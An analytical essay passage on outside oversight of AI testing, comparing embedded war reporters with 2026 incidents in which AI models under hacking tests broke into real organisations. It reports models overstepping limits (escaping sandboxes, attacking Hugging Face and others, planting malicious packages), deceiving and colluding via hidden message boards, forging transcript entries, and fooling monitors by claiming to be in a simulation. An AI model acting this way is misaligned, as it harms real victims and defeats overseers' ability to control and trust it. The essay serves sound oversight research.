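A reporter who had watched one run of the blackmail test would very probably have seen a threat, since most runs ended in one. Their article would have been vivid and accurate, but it might have misled readers even more than the headlines did, because an eyewitness account makes a staged test sound like a real event.

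The reporter could have learned more by staying with the testers while they wrote the scenario, including how many versions they tried before the model turned to blackmail and whether they expected it to. If they kept changing the emails until it did, the published test was closer to a demonstration than to an experiment, in Harry Collins's sense of those terms. The reporter could also have recorded whether anyone on the staff thought it was misleading to print the 84% figure, and who decided how prominent the section should be. None of this would appear in the transcripts of the final runs.

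Other questions can be answered only from the full set of transcripts. These contain the exact instructions and emails, so readers can judge how strongly the set-up pushed the model towards blackmail. They also show whether the model tried something milder first, such as pleading with a manager, and whether it wrote that it suspected a test. Readers can recount the cases behind the 84% figure, or notice a familiar name that the company's summary left out. Unlike the real incidents in AI tests in July 2026, these simulations harmed nobody, and their transcripts held little that was dangerous to publish.

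### Embedded reporters in Iraq

A reporter who depends on one company for access may come to see things as its staff do. Nobody seems to have measured this in reporting on AI. The best evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when about 600 journalists embedded with American and allied military units. They slept beside the soldiers and relied on them for food, transport and protection.

The Pentagon had reasons for embedding reporters with troops that an AI company might also give for inviting them to safety tests. Bryan Whitman, a Pentagon spokesman, said that Saddam Hussein was a practised liar and that the best defence was "objective third-party accounts from professional observers". He also thought Americans deserved to see how well trained their forces were.

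The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance (PAG) on Embedding Media During Possible Future Operations/Deployments* (2003) promised reporters "long-term, minimally restrictive access". In return, reporters signed ground rules before joining a unit, agreeing not to reveal information that would help Iraqi forces, such as when and where an attack would take place. The military could send home anyone who broke the rules. The rules were "in no way intended" to stop embarrassing or negative news, according to a copy from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

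Accounts differ on whether officers could read articles before publication. Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, by the sociologist Andrew Lindner, says that reporters had to agree to this. But an Army spokesman told RFE/RL that his staff would not review or censor anything and would take reporters at their word. ENR's *Defense Dept. Establishes Ground Rules for Reporters Covering U.S. Forces* (2002), which covers an earlier set of rules, may explain the difference. Under those rules, officers did not generally review articles, but they could check one for classified information if they had given its author special access.

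That exception would suit a reporter at a biological weapons test, provided that the check covered only hazards on a list agreed beforehand.

### What the embedded reporters wrote

In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues examined 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days of ground operations in Iraq and in the earlier wars in Afghanistan and the Gulf. On a seven-point scale of how favourable an article was to the military, those by embedded reporters averaged 4.27 and those by other reporters averaged 3.42. The middle of the scale is 4, so the embedded reporters were only mildly favourable. On a five-point scale of how trustworthy the soldiers appeared, the scores were 4.66 and 3.92.

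The study has two weaknesses. Military public affairs staff taking a university course scored the articles. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any bias would have affected both groups of articles. The comparison also appears to pool the three wars. Fewer than half the scored articles were about Iraq, so most of the articles by non-embedded reporters probably came from the earlier wars. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the wars.

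*A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) reduces the second worry because its 452 articles were all about Iraq, from the invasion and from the occupation in late 2004. Embedded reporters were again more positive about the military and implied more trust in its members than nonembedded reporters did. However, military public affairs staff again scored the articles.

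On television, the difference in tone was small. According to Contexts, Aday and colleagues (2005) compared news programmes from several countries and found a supportive tone in 9% of embedded reports and 5.6% of reports by journalists working independently. Pfau and colleagues found that newspaper coverage as a whole was no more favourable to the military in Iraq, where reporters were embedded, than it had been in the two earlier wars.

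The embedded reporters differed far more in what they covered. Lindner and two assistants examined 742 articles by 156 print journalists from the first six weeks of the war, when at least 2,100 Iraqi civilians died. Embedded reporters mentioned civilian deaths in 12% of their articles, reporters who travelled independently in 30%, and reporters based in Baghdad in half. According to PR Watch's *In Iraq, Reporters Quote the GIs That Embed Them*, embedded reporters used soldiers as sources in 93% of their articles and Iraqis in 41%, while independent reporters used soldiers in 43% and Iraqis in 73%.

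About half of the articles by embedded reporters dealt with combat or troop movements, but the reporters could not leave their units to find out what had happened in the next village. One of them, George Wilson, compared himself to the second dog in a sled team, which sees a lot of the dog in front and cannot stop to explore. The reporters in Baghdad also had a limited view, since they saw mostly the civilian side.

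Unlike some election observers, reporters were not assigned to these groups by lottery. A newspaper with several people in Iraq may have left the civilian stories to those outside the units, so the 12% may partly reflect a division of labour. Someone who read all the coverage would then have missed little, but someone who read only the embedded reporter's articles would still have learned much less about the dead.

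The Project for Excellence in Journalism's *Embedded Reporters* shows a similar gap on American television. Its researchers watched 40.5 hours of news from three of the first six days and found 108 embedded reports. Of these, 94% were mainly factual and 41% were about combat or its results. Viewers could see weapons being fired in 21% of the reports, but no report showed a bullet or shell hitting a person. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of this gap was due to embedding and how much to broadcasters' usual reluctance to show people being killed.

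Speed also caused trouble. Six in ten of the reports were live and unedited. When a grenade attack killed Americans at a camp in Kuwait, one channel's account of the suspects changed within minutes from possible infiltrators to two foreign translators in desert camouflage. The military soon arrested an American soldier. The researchers thought many of the best reports were ones journalists had written and edited after the fighting was over.

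### Sympathy and position

The Iraq studies suggest that embedding skewed coverage more through whom reporters left out than through the favorable tone that critics worried about capture tend to look for. Embedded reporters did write more warmly about their hosts, but the effect was modest, and readers can often spot a flattering article. It is much harder to notice that an article leaves out people outside the host group. Most of that omission happened because reporters could not leave their hosts' location, rather than because they had become friends with them.

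A reporter inside an AI company would be in less danger than one in a tank and could go home at night, so the bonds with the staff would probably be weaker. But the reporter would still hear mostly from the testers, and would be unlikely to meet a customer the model had misled or an employee who had resigned over a release. The reporter also wouldn't see the tests the company had decided not to run. Laurence was a favoured reporter who went as far as writing official announcements for the atomic bomb project, but a reporter who wrote nothing for an AI company could still miss most of these things.

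Embedding also had benefits, and the Project for Excellence in Journalism concluded that it served Americans better than the small, restricted press groups of the 1991 Gulf War. On the third day of its sample, John Roberts of CBS reported that Marines were angry because they had been told Nasiriyah was safe before they lost men there. The researchers thought his report made the intensity of the battle clearer than others did that day. A reporter who is present when something goes wrong can hear about it from the people it happened to, before their employer has agreed on an explanation. No outsider was present during the Claude 3.7 Sonnet scare.

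Pfau and colleagues found that embedded reporters differed most from other reporters in how much their articles focused on particular people and events instead of the wider picture. On a five-point scale, embedded reporters averaged 4.56 and the others 2.82. This focus would be a particular problem in AI testing, where one dramatic run may be a rare exception among thousands. A reporter who describes such a run should also give the total number of runs and say how many ended the same way, and the company should agree before the visit to supply those figures.

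During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, newspaper readers could at least compare reports by journalists traveling with troops to reports by journalists in Baghdad. A company that admits a reporter to a test could allow a similar comparison by releasing the full transcripts at the same time to other reporters, including ones it would never have invited. It would have to remove dangerous passages first, and it could mark where it had cut them.

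## The AI test incidents of July 2026 and their investigation

In 2026, AI models taking tests of their hacking skill broke into the computers of real organisations, whereas the engineer in the blackmail test was fictional. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that they could measure everything the models could do. No outside witness was present, and the public learned what had happened mainly from the organisations that ran the tests.

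### Three disclosures in two weeks

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The models were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other. They found ways to get both, and on 11 July they began breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to cheat on the test.

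Hugging Face shut them out two days later and announced the intrusion on 16 July, though Willison notes that it did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert about unusual use of credentials went off at OpenAI on 19 July. Staff connected it to the attack the next day, and the company told the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

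The first announcement by OpenAI (2026) was incomplete. A week later the company added that the models had also broken into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more during other tests. In a later talk at the Black Hat security conference, it disclosed that the models had been leaving each other messages on unauthorised message boards since May. Its account of 26 August added that one of its teams had seen some of this activity, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages. OpenAI may not have understood most of this on 21 July, although part of the company had seen a warning sign almost two months earlier.

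Outsiders soon asked for more details from OpenAI. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

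Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Staff found three incidents within a day, tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. In each case the model was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

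One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 systems installed it within about an hour. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The public might never have known about the incidents if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Anthropic withheld the victims' names and all but one of the transcripts, which it said was for the victims' protection.

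The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident that week. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment.

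The institute made this public on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute did not name the project in its summary and could not yet say when the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. It said it intended to share more as its investigation continued.

OpenAI and UK AISI discovered the problem through general security alarms, and Anthropic looked only after a competitor's announcement. None of the three found it by watching its test. UK AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. A lay witness could have asked who was reading the models' commands and reported that nobody was, even without being able to interpret them.

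### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic had said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed, from runs in which the models had also had internet access. The set included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. This incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic had told the public that the earliest were in April.

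Anthropic explained the gap in a second post, soon after the end of August. For the first search, it had relied on AI agents, models that carry out a job on their own, to find the relevant transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The figure of 141,006 was therefore an exact count of the transcripts found, but it left out others that should have been searched, and readers of the July post could not have known this.

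Anthropic then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A manual review was not feasible, since the flagged transcripts alone would have taken one person more than 70 years of full-time work at one minute each. But using Claude to read them is a weakness. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the known incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and they accepted this. The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, though staff already knew what they were looking for.

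Anthropic's staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident. They found it because they had to give an outsider a complete set of records, which meant working out what belonged in the set and where all the records were. Finding enough examples for an announcement does not require this. An outside inquiry can therefore improve the evidence before the outsider reads any of it.

This is one case, reported by the company itself, and a later internal check might have found the same transcripts. The benefit also depended on the company's honesty. An employee who found an embarrassing transcript while preparing the file could have left it out, and METR would probably not have known. An outsider therefore needs a way to check that the file is complete. The company could help by writing down in advance which collections it will search and how, and giving the outsider that description with the results.

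The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' conduct, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Anthropic conceded that it had earlier relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

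The newest of the three models may have stopped its attack only by luck. The July post had stressed that it stopped once it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. A witness to the original run would have accurately reported that the model stopped, without knowing that it usually continued when restarted.

### METR's proposal

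On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the investigations or reviewing them closely. METR did not regard the attack on Hugging Face as an isolated event, because it had documented 44 incidents at several companies in a report that May.

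Its questions for investigators about what happened include which models took part, what safeguards were on, whether the models deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its questions about causes are whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would deal with that.

Answering these questions requires a lot of access. METR wanted investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. A full investigation might take months, so METR suggested shorter ones first to establish basic facts. METR says its proposal also covers how to share the findings, and its agreement with OpenAI shows what one company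 was willing to accept on that point.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR reached that agreement the day after it published its proposal. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices for a planned two-day visit. They returned twice and spent six days there in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

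The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. METR could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated itself. The inquiry covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened that day. This period excluded the warning signs in May and the six days after it ended, when the models attacked OpenAI's own network.

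The investigators also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators spoke to nine researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

OpenAI's transcripts raised the same problem as Anthropic's. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how it had chosen them and pointed out that the set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search for every agent that had used the main message board, and the total rose to about 1,300. The extra material led METR to revise its report substantially. For instance, the investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on the last visit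 that it was an agent's name.

METR then checked whether the larger set was complete, using a separate record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both records, but to omit a transcript undetected, it would have had to alter the messages too. Anyone who receives AI transcripts could ask for a second record to check them against, such as a log of network traffic.

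Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model's analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan. METR says it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose.

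At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were also partly false, because the agents had learned to make a command appear in the record with a result it had not produced. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious trials. It found no sign that anyone had rewritten an important event, but a good forgery would be hard to find. A complete transcript is usually nearly as good as watching the test live, but it may not be if the model under test can alter it.

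OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had over a hundred. METR changed the public report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

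METR addressed the deletions at the start of its report, stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing further that was important to the conclusions. This tells readers whether a deletion matters without revealing what was deleted. In a footnote, METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the influence is a real weakness. OpenAI had power over the investigators' report and could decline to invite them again, whereas in an American air accident inquiry the public agency decides what the manufacturer may say.

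The report was still more informative than anything OpenAI had published in July. It disclosed that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had taken part despite recognising that it was outside their task.

Anthropic offered METR broader terms. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, and permits employees to share confidential information. UK AISI also planned a METR review but had not settled its scope when it published in August. By 5 November METR had listed no report on either review. Its list also shows how much depends on this one organisation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack on Hugging Face became known, and a new Claude model in September. An investigator that also tests models before release may have to examine why it did not find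 a problem in its own tests.

### Disclosure and publicity

When a developer announces that its model has hacked real companies, it also tells the public that the model is good at hacking. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to an earlier article on Anthropic's disclosure with the headline question "Real worry or marketing?" Some of the companies' wording could be read as marketing. OpenAI's first post mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of how well such models perform, and encouraged security teams to apply for its special access programme. Anthropic ended its July post with a comparison that favoured it over OpenAI, since it had searched its records without waiting for a victim to complain.

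The companies gave other reasons for publishing. OpenAI said it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand what models could now do, and Anthropic urged other companies to search their own records. The strongest evidence that the incidents were more than marketing comes from Hugging Face, which reported the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible, and from UK AISI, which has no model to sell and saw Claude Mythos 5 attack real targets in its own test. Disclosure also had downsides for Anthropic, which had to tell organisations that its model had broken into their systems unnoticed, and then had to retract part of its explanation.

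The companies' desire for good publicity is more likely to have influenced how they described the incidents than to have led them to invent any. Anthropic later withdrew or weakened its most favourable July claims, which concerned what its models believed and how the newest one behaved. A reader of a company's first account can reasonably accept that the event happened while waiting for someone outside the company to confirm the explanation.

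A law could make disclosure depend less on the company's goodwill, but the bill that cited this case would have done little here. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report certain serious events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the requirement applies only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". All the incidents described here happened during tests.

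### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were allegedly dismissed for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

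OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company did not tie the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a public statement on 9 October, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

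The day before, the researchers had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to The Information, a technology news site. They also said that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been integral to the job until the week before. Each described different circumstances. Korbak said managers had told him, in person but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive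 details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. They cannot check OpenAI's charge because the company has not said what information it means, though it may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. The researchers have an interest in being believed. Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to speak to an outside investigator could still disclose more than the rules allow.

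METR had learned from OpenAI's staff how the company selected its transcripts. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a researcher who has just seen the contact person escorted from the building may answer METR's questions more cautiously. The three who were dismissed feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. On 22 October METR published the results of three weeks spent testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, so the relationship had not visibly ended, although the testing may have preceded the dismissals.

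A written rule on sharing confidential information would protect both the company and its staff. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least states that employees may share such information. An agreement could also name who may share it, list what they must not reveal, and require a record of what they hand over. In a dispute, an independent reviewer could then check that record against the rule without publishing the secrets the record contains.

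## Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies

METR's investigators reached OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face was over, and they could not question the model behind most of it. Evaluators embedded in the company for weeks or months would already have been there, and they can examine a model during training. Although these evaluators are not witnesses, their contracts are a good guide to what an AI company will let outsiders see and publish.

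### From finished models to models in training

OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 (2023), as it describes in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams tested, among other things, whether the model would deceive people, whether it could plan laboratory work and how good it was at hacking. But across the industry, outside testers often got only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

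Apollo gives three reasons why testing a finished model is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can test those by questioning the model. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose so early in development that tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

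METR tried a broader arrangement in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report.

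METR assessed whole companies instead of particular models, and it designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release something. This schedule makes it harder for a company to rush evaluators in the last week before a launch. But METR needed the companies' approval to publish what it knew, so it could base a conclusion on facts that readers never saw.

### The promises of September 2026

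In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment. Anthropic pledged first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a post on X. Elon Musk, Google's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for outside organisations to work inside AI companies.

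A post on X left the details open, but ten days later OpenAI published a document on what it wanted these outside evaluators to do. It was written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that the document is based on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as that the model has never tried to evade its monitors during internal use. The company should state which risks and conditions the claim covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state what remains uncertain.

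Under this plan, outsiders would check whether the evidence supports the company's claims, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training rewards deception. This gives evaluators specific claims to confirm or refute. But the company writes those claims, so they will omit any danger that nobody there thought of. OpenAI says access should also let outsiders identify risks it has missed. That depends on how far they may investigate beyond the company's claims.

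The document would also give companies time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This delay is sensible when others could exploit the flaw. But readers may then learn of the problem and its repair together, so the evaluator should describe the company's safeguards as they were before the repair.

OpenAI presented the agreements it signed in November as fulfilling commitments under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but points out that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger promise of 12 September.

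On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Customers could not have learned this by using Anthropic's products. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for regulation. The report affected the public debate within two weeks, but calls for regulation do not show that Anthropic changed its practices.

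### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with quite different jobs: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR decides what to investigate within that run. It can question versions of the model saved during training and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

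Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

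Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is closer to consulting than to independent assessment, although it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms.

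| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months, with a team of six |
| Models | A handful, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally | Selected public and unreleased models, and versions saved during training |
| Records | Selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | Relevant training data, test results, and behaviour that monitors flagged |
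| Material OpenAI may ask to remove | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Limits the evaluator may disclose | Requests for access, OpenAI's answers, and the effect on the conclusions | Questions it could not assess, and the effect of any removals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its inquiry, and treats this right as an essential part of the agreement with the company. The evaluator can explain these limits without revealing the company's secrets, and doing so stops readers from mistaking a narrow inquiry for a thorough one. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack would have been much less useful without its account of what OpenAI had put off limits.

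Other terms give OpenAI considerable control over the work. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable checks on people who will see a company's secrets, but OpenAI could also use its approval power to keep out a persistent critic.

Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI provides the computing power, the devices and a temporary workspace. Using OpenAI's equipment protects the company's secrets, but it may also let OpenAI see what Transluce is looking at. Transluce can bring some of its own tests and software and can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

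### Talking to employees

The strictest of Apollo's terms concern conversations. NPR reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, the terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

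Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can ask for the monitor's log. If the log has a gap, Apollo has established that the monitor was off and can report it, unless OpenAI asks to remove it as confidential. If OpenAI neither provides the log nor attests that the monitor was off, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had said.

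There is a case for this rule because employees misremember, and one engineer's guess should not appear in print as a fact about the company. But the company whose conduct is in question can withhold its confirmation, whereas in an American air accident inquiry a public agency verifies the facts.

The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it with an evaluator if those managers will hear about the conversation first, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

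### An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model

A hypothetical finding illustrates the effect of the terms in Transluce's agreement. In the third week, an evaluator reads 500 transcripts from a model that OpenAI uses only internally. In 30 of them, the model falsely told a user that it had finished a task. OpenAI's own test for deception had flagged only ten of the 30.

The evaluator asks for 5,000 more transcripts to find out whether this is typical. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will then report the request and the refusal, and readers can draw conclusions from that.

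Next, Transluce writes its report and sends it to OpenAI, which can ask for removals. Transluce can contest these requests with its contact at the company, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the complete report regardless of what happens to the public version, including the 30 false statements and the 20 that OpenAI's test missed.

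The public version omits all of this. OpenAI does not need to request a removal, because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds the same weakness when it runs the test on a released model, it can publish that result, subject to the usual removals. Otherwise, it can say that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers could not tell from that statement whether the missing result was alarming or trivial. Nor does a missing result indicate a problem, since the ban covers good results as well as bad ones.

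OpenAI's ban is understandable, since competitors would like to know what its next model can do. But internal models can also harm people outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased research model, and METR was still able to publish a good deal about it. A rule could protect commercial secrets while letting evaluators publish the finding without the model's name or its scores on other tests, or after a fixed date.

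Apollo's terms might let it publish a similar finding. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unwelcome. The disclosure terms Mowshowitz quotes also don't ban publishing results about unreleased models. The public might then read that a model had tried to undermine its developers' control, without seeing the transcript of the attempt.

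The committee is the strongest safeguard in the Transluce agreement because it has authority over the company and will see the whole finding. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, unlike the public agency that backed the AstraZeneca monitoring board. None of the terms Transluce has listed requires the committee to reply or act.

### The Forum's five conditions

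On 18 September, between the promises and the contracts, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside testing, issued an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

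1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. An AI company does not own them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may remove material only for a limited time and on listed grounds, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
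4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators' funding is secure even when they produce such results.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' data are an exception.

OpenAI's agreements do best on the second condition, because OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities. The agreements partly meet the third, because Transluce and Apollo can describe their terms and Transluce can go to the board's committee. But the Forum would limit removals to a short list of grounds, whereas OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. The ban on results about internal models also has no stated end date.

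The agreements fall furthest short on the fifth condition. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. On the fourth condition, the terms Transluce lists include no protection against retaliation. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, so it could not retaliate by cutting one, but it could decline to go ahead with the larger assessment that the two have agreed to plan for early 2027.

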